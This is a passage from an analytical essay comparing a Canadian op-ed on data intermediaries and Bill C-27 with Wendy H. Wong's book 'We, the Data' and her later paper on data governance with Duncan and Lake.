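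Their answer to conflicts of interest is partial. Members could leave an association, sue it for disloyalty or join a rival, and associations could sue each other over deals that harmed their members. If too many associations wanted to bargain with one company, they would have to combine. A joint offer would need the support of a majority of the associations, or of those representing 75% of the members, and two-thirds of the associations in any one size group (small, medium or large) could block it. These rules give minorities some protection, but they don't settle how a negotiator should choose between members who want money and members who want privacy.

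Funding is a bigger difficulty. The brief suggests membership fees, regulated charges to companies, donations or a share of the payments members receive. But if everyone gets the main privacy protections by default, people have little reason to pay fees to the association that won them. Associations that sell access to data would support themselves more easily than those that try to stop its collection. Cochrane and colleagues suggest that associations trying to stop collection could operate as charities, which would leave them dependent on donors.

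The plan also leaves a risk of political abuse. Associations would need a charter from a regulator, which would judge whether they served the public interest and could revoke the charter. A government that disliked an association's religion or politics might use those powers against it. Certification is meant to stop companies from setting up associations friendly to them and fraudsters from inventing members, but it also gives officials influence over organisations that are supposed to be independent.

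Like Duncan and Wong, Cochrane and colleagues doubt that conventional regulation can keep up with technology. Yet the system Cochrane and colleagues propose would need a regulator to charter associations, check that they represent the people they claim to, limit the number of bargaining units and oversee arbitration. Companies could contest many of these decisions, so the first agreement might take years.

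## How does the essay relate to Wong's book "We, the Data"?

*We, the Data* came out in October 2023, a year after the op-ed, and offers a different solution to much the same problem. Wong (2023) wants companies and states to respect human rights in how they treat data about people, and does not propose organisations that bargain with companies. She also wants everyone to have a right to data literacy, a basic understanding of how and why organisations turn behaviour into data.

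### Co-created data

Wong starts from the observation that data about people require two parties, one who does something and another who wants a record of it. For example, a Ring video doorbell captures footage of a woman walking past a house only because she took the walk and the homeowner put up the camera. Wong calls such data co-created, and concludes that neither the source nor the collector has a full claim to them.

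Co-creation is one of four features that make data "sticky", Wong's term for data that people can't easily get rid of. She lists the others in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *'We, the Data'* (2023), an interview about the book. Data record mundane behaviour that people can't avoid, such as walking or using a search engine. They are effectively permanent, because nobody knows where all the copies go. And companies link them to other data when they sell, share and pool them.

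The book illustrates this with two women looking for housing. Rafaela Aldaco lost a place in a housing programme after a background check turned up a battery conviction from when she was 18. The courts had expunged it, but a screening company still had the data. She sued the company and lost. Samantha Johnson's background reports mixed her up with five other women, one of whom was in jail at the time. She found a home only by persuading a landlord that the crimes weren't hers.

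Johnson and Aldaco needed different remedies. A right to correct data would have suited Johnson, provided she learned of the error in time. Aldaco's record was about the right person, so she would have needed a right to erasure that applied to every company with a copy.

### Why Wong finds data rights wanting

The book's third chapter covers three ways of defining people's rights over data: property, the right to be forgotten, and privacy. Wong argues that co-creation is a problem for all three. In *Kolonisasi Kewargaan Digital*, a review in an Indonesian political science journal, Al Akbar (2026) explains that Wong thinks attempts to protect people often remain limited to the language of ownership. Reformers then propose stronger property rights, or a right to delete, for something that no single party can fully own.

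Doorbell camera footage shows why it is difficult to treat data as property. If a passer-by owned the footage, she could stop the homeowner from keeping a record of his own porch, but if he owned it, he could sell recordings of her commute. The right to be forgotten is difficult to apply once data has been copied, as Aldaco found.

Wong has two objections to relying on privacy. In the institute's interview, she says many people respond to privacy warnings with "So what?", because they believe they have done nothing wrong. She makes the more important objection in *Does privacy exist anymore?*, a late 2023 interview with The Creative Process. She argues that collecting some kinds of data is excessive and violates people's autonomy and dignity, and that a company cannot repair that afterwards by keeping the data private.

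The argument from co-creation is stronger against ownership than against the rights in Bill C-27. A patient can have a right to see and correct a doctor's notes without owning them. Of the four rights the op-ed lists (access, correction, erasure and transfer), only erasure is clearly one of the chapter's three targets. Wong does not reject data rights altogether, but says they will fall short unless they reflect the fact that data are co-created and collective. This is close to the op-ed's position that individual rights are welcome but insufficient.

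Co-creation is also a limited explanation of collective harm. It describes a relationship between the source of data and its collector, but people who pay more because of somebody else's data are neither. The linking of data explains their situation better. Wong makes the collective point separately, saying she avoids the phrases "your data" and "my data" because companies mainly use data to sort people into groups.

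### Stakeholders and human rights

Privacy laws often call people "data subjects". Wong dislikes the term because subjects, unlike citizens, may have no say in the rules they live under. She considers "data citizens", but people are not citizens of corporations, and not everyone can afford to be a shareholder. She settles on "stakeholders", people who have an interest in how and why organisations collect data about them and are entitled to influence that collection.

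Wong bases that entitlement on human rights. She draws on four values that René Cassin, who helped draft the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, saw as its foundation: autonomy, dignity, equality and community. She prefers these to a list of specific rights because technology will keep changing how each right applies.

Wong illustrates these values with an invented family. Claire, the mother, counts fifty video doorbells on a ten-minute walk to the grocery store and realises that they mostly film children, local customers and people who have to walk or take public transit to work. Those people can't easily avoid the cameras, which is a problem for autonomy, and they are filmed more than others, which is a problem for equality. Claire wants to switch off the family's camera, but one of her sons replies that this won't prevent surveillance unless all the neighbours do the same.

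The example illustrates a collective problem well, but it also shows a weakness in the four values. Claire feels that the cameras have made the street oppressive, while her husband thinks they help neighbours protect each other's children. Both can appeal to community, and Wong says the four values can't be reduced to simple definitions, so a regulator would still need a rule for deciding between the two views.

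Enforcement is also difficult because international human rights law mainly binds states, while private companies and homeowners run the doorbells. Wong acknowledges this gap and wants human rights to apply to companies too. She puts much of her hope in changing norms, citing the activists who put a ban on land mines on the international agenda. That approach is plausible but slow, and it gives Aldaco no claim to bring to court.

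### A right to data literacy

Wong proposes expanding the existing right to education to include data literacy. She wants people to understand why a device gives the results it does, including the choices that programmers made about data and assumptions. This is more than learning to use a smartphone, but it doesn't mean training everyone as a data scientist. She praises Estonia's school programmes but notes that curricula take time to change, so she wants governments to fund public libraries to teach data literacy in the meantime. Libraries already help people learn to read and could reach adults who have left school.

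Wong's main aim in promoting data literacy is political, as she thinks people who understand datafication will make stronger demands together. If the aim were to help people make better choices as consumers, the objections to informed consent would apply to data literacy too. Poon (2024) reviews the book warmly in *On data's 'practical immortality'* but still calls widespread data literacy "an admittedly lofty goal", given how short attention spans have become.

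### The two texts compared

| | Op-ed | Book |
|---|---|---|
| Individual control | People can't foresee what they are agreeing to | Giving up a device is costly for the user, and the company hardly notices |
| Collective character of data | Data gain value when companies combine them | The same, and private choices such as installing a doorbell affect everyone who passes |
| Large technology companies | Too strong for individuals to negotiate with | They also govern, for example by setting rules on what billions of users may post |
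| Stakeholders | Intermediaries expand their members' role as stakeholders | Everyone is a stakeholder already, because everyone has human rights |
| Remedy | Legal recognition for intermediaries | Human rights applied to data, and a right to data literacy |
| Audience and scale | Canadian newspaper readers; one federal bill | General readers; a global framework |

Wong does not mention data trusts, cooperatives or unions in the book's opening chapter, which outlines the other chapters, or in her five-point summary, also titled *We, the Data*. Intermediaries are therefore not among the book's main proposals. The nearest equivalents are non-governmental organisations and social movements, which can take on some of the burden of organising. But she expects them to campaign for new norms, not to negotiate prices or terms of service.

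The remedies complement each other more than this contrast suggests. Wong names two obstacles to collective action on data: people haven't realised what is at stake for them, and those who have are weak individually and would find it hard to organise. Data literacy addresses the first obstacle and intermediaries address the second. A data union would struggle to recruit people who saw no problem, and well-informed people would have little influence without an organisation.

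The book also gives reasons to doubt the op-ed's optimism. Wong writes that a group usually has to be small enough for its members to feel invested, whereas datafication affects everyone. In the institute's interview, she adds that people whom algorithms have grouped together have no common identity or cause to organise around. This is a serious problem for intermediaries, and the op-ed does not discuss it. It is also a better argument about democracy than the op-ed's sentence on election manipulation, because it concerns how datafication may affect political life even between elections.

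Wong is friendlier to government in the interview than she and Duncan were in the op-ed. She calls for better public policy and says that regulating data effectively regulates algorithms as well.

### Does the op-ed anticipate the book?

Wong had probably begun drafting the book before she co-wrote the essay, although the essay was published first. The Schwartz Reisman Institute says she developed the book's core ideas and did the initial drafting while she was one of its research leads, a post she dates on her website to 2020–2022. By the time the essay appeared, she was a faculty affiliate.

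Wong had also been discussing the subject in public. *Our Data, Whose Democracy?*, an episode of the podcast *Neither Free Nor Fair?* that probably dates from 2021, featured her on datafication, human rights and the regulation of large technology companies. On 17 February 2022, eight months before the op-ed, she co-hosted an event called "What does it mean to have data rights?" The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *SRI Kitchen Table explores data rights in a world of power imbalances* reports that one panellist, the political economist and technologist Divya Siddarth, had proposed data cooperatives that would deal with companies on people's behalf and owe them a duty of loyalty. The op-ed later offered the same idea as its central remedy.

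Duncan also brought his own ideas to the essay. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The humanity of data* describes his talk on Bill C-11, the predecessor of Bill C-27. He argued that people's social and technical interactions always shape the data about them, which resembles Wong's idea of co-creation. He also criticised data trusts for managing data as property while ignoring the conditions in which people produce it. The op-ed includes a data trust among its examples but doesn't repeat that criticism.

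The op-ed is therefore better described as a product of the same period of work as the book, and "anticipates" is misleading. In it, Wong and Duncan applied a shared diagnosis to a particular bill and chose a remedy that Parliament could enact.

### The later paper with David Lake

Wong and Duncan, joined by the political scientist David Lake, returned to the argument in *Why data about people are so hard to govern* (Wong, Duncan and Lake, 2025), which first appeared online in 2024. They start from the fact that data are easy to copy and transfer, which makes them useful but hard for people to control once someone has collected them. Data are also co-created, and a collector gains almost nothing by adding a single data point to the rest, so individuals have almost nothing to bargain with. Meanwhile, the companies with the most data can make more accurate predictions, so a few large firms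 tend to dominate.

A large collection of data can be powerful even when each record adds almost nothing to it. Suppose a company has data on 1 million similar people, and its prediction error is inversely proportional to the square root of that number, as with many statistical estimates. If one person withdraws, the error rises by about 0.00005%. If 10,000 withdraw together, it rises by only 0.5%, and if half withdraw, it rises by 41%. But a rival with data on just 10,000 people would have ten times the error.

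This improves on the op-ed's claim that one person's data become valuable only in bulk, because it explains why individuals are weak negotiators. It also supports the objection that a small association would have little leverage.

Wong and colleagues also give a better reason than slowness for doubting government regulation. They expect platforms' market power over individuals to carry over into politics, so public solutions will probably be insufficient too. They conclude that some form of collective governance is necessary. But if companies can weaken privacy laws, they can presumably also weaken the law the op-ed requests, which would give intermediaries real power over platforms.

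The article examines one public, one private and one collective effort: the GDPR, the "privacy nutrition labels" in Apple's App Store, and Canada's First Nations Information Governance Centre. The centre would have been a better Canadian example for the op-ed than the Sidewalk Labs data trust. However, First Nations have shared histories and their own governments, unlike the owners of a particular phone whom a shop's algorithm has grouped together.

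### Reception and later statements

The book won the 2024 Balsillie Prize for Public Policy, a $60,000 award for Canadian-interest nonfiction. According to Quill and Quire's *Wendy H. Wong wins 2024 Balsillie Prize for Public Policy* (2024), the jury considered 58 titles and called the book "highly compelling and original". It was also shortlisted for the 2024 Lionel Gelber Prize for books on international affairs. The publisher's page at Penguin Random House quotes praise from Science and the Journal of Democracy, though publishers select favourable quotes.

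Al Akbar admires the book but thinks Wong describes how data stick to people without fully explaining why this matters so much morally. He also doubts that the language of human rights is adequate, because individual rights often miss the collective and structural side of digital power. This criticism is very close to what Wong and Duncan said about Bill C-27. It is only partly fair to the book, since community is one of Wong's four values and she complains that discussions of digital literacy focus too much on individuals. Still, her most concrete proposal is an individual right.

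Wong has since paid more attention to what might make companies behave better. In CDSN's *Episode 4.26*, an October 2026 podcast that she co-hosts, she discusses international cooperative incentives for large technology companies and punishment for those that break trust or the law. This extends her point in her late 2023 interview that incentives for companies to collect only the data they need would change how people interact with technology. Bill C-27 would have legally required companies to limit their data collection in this way.
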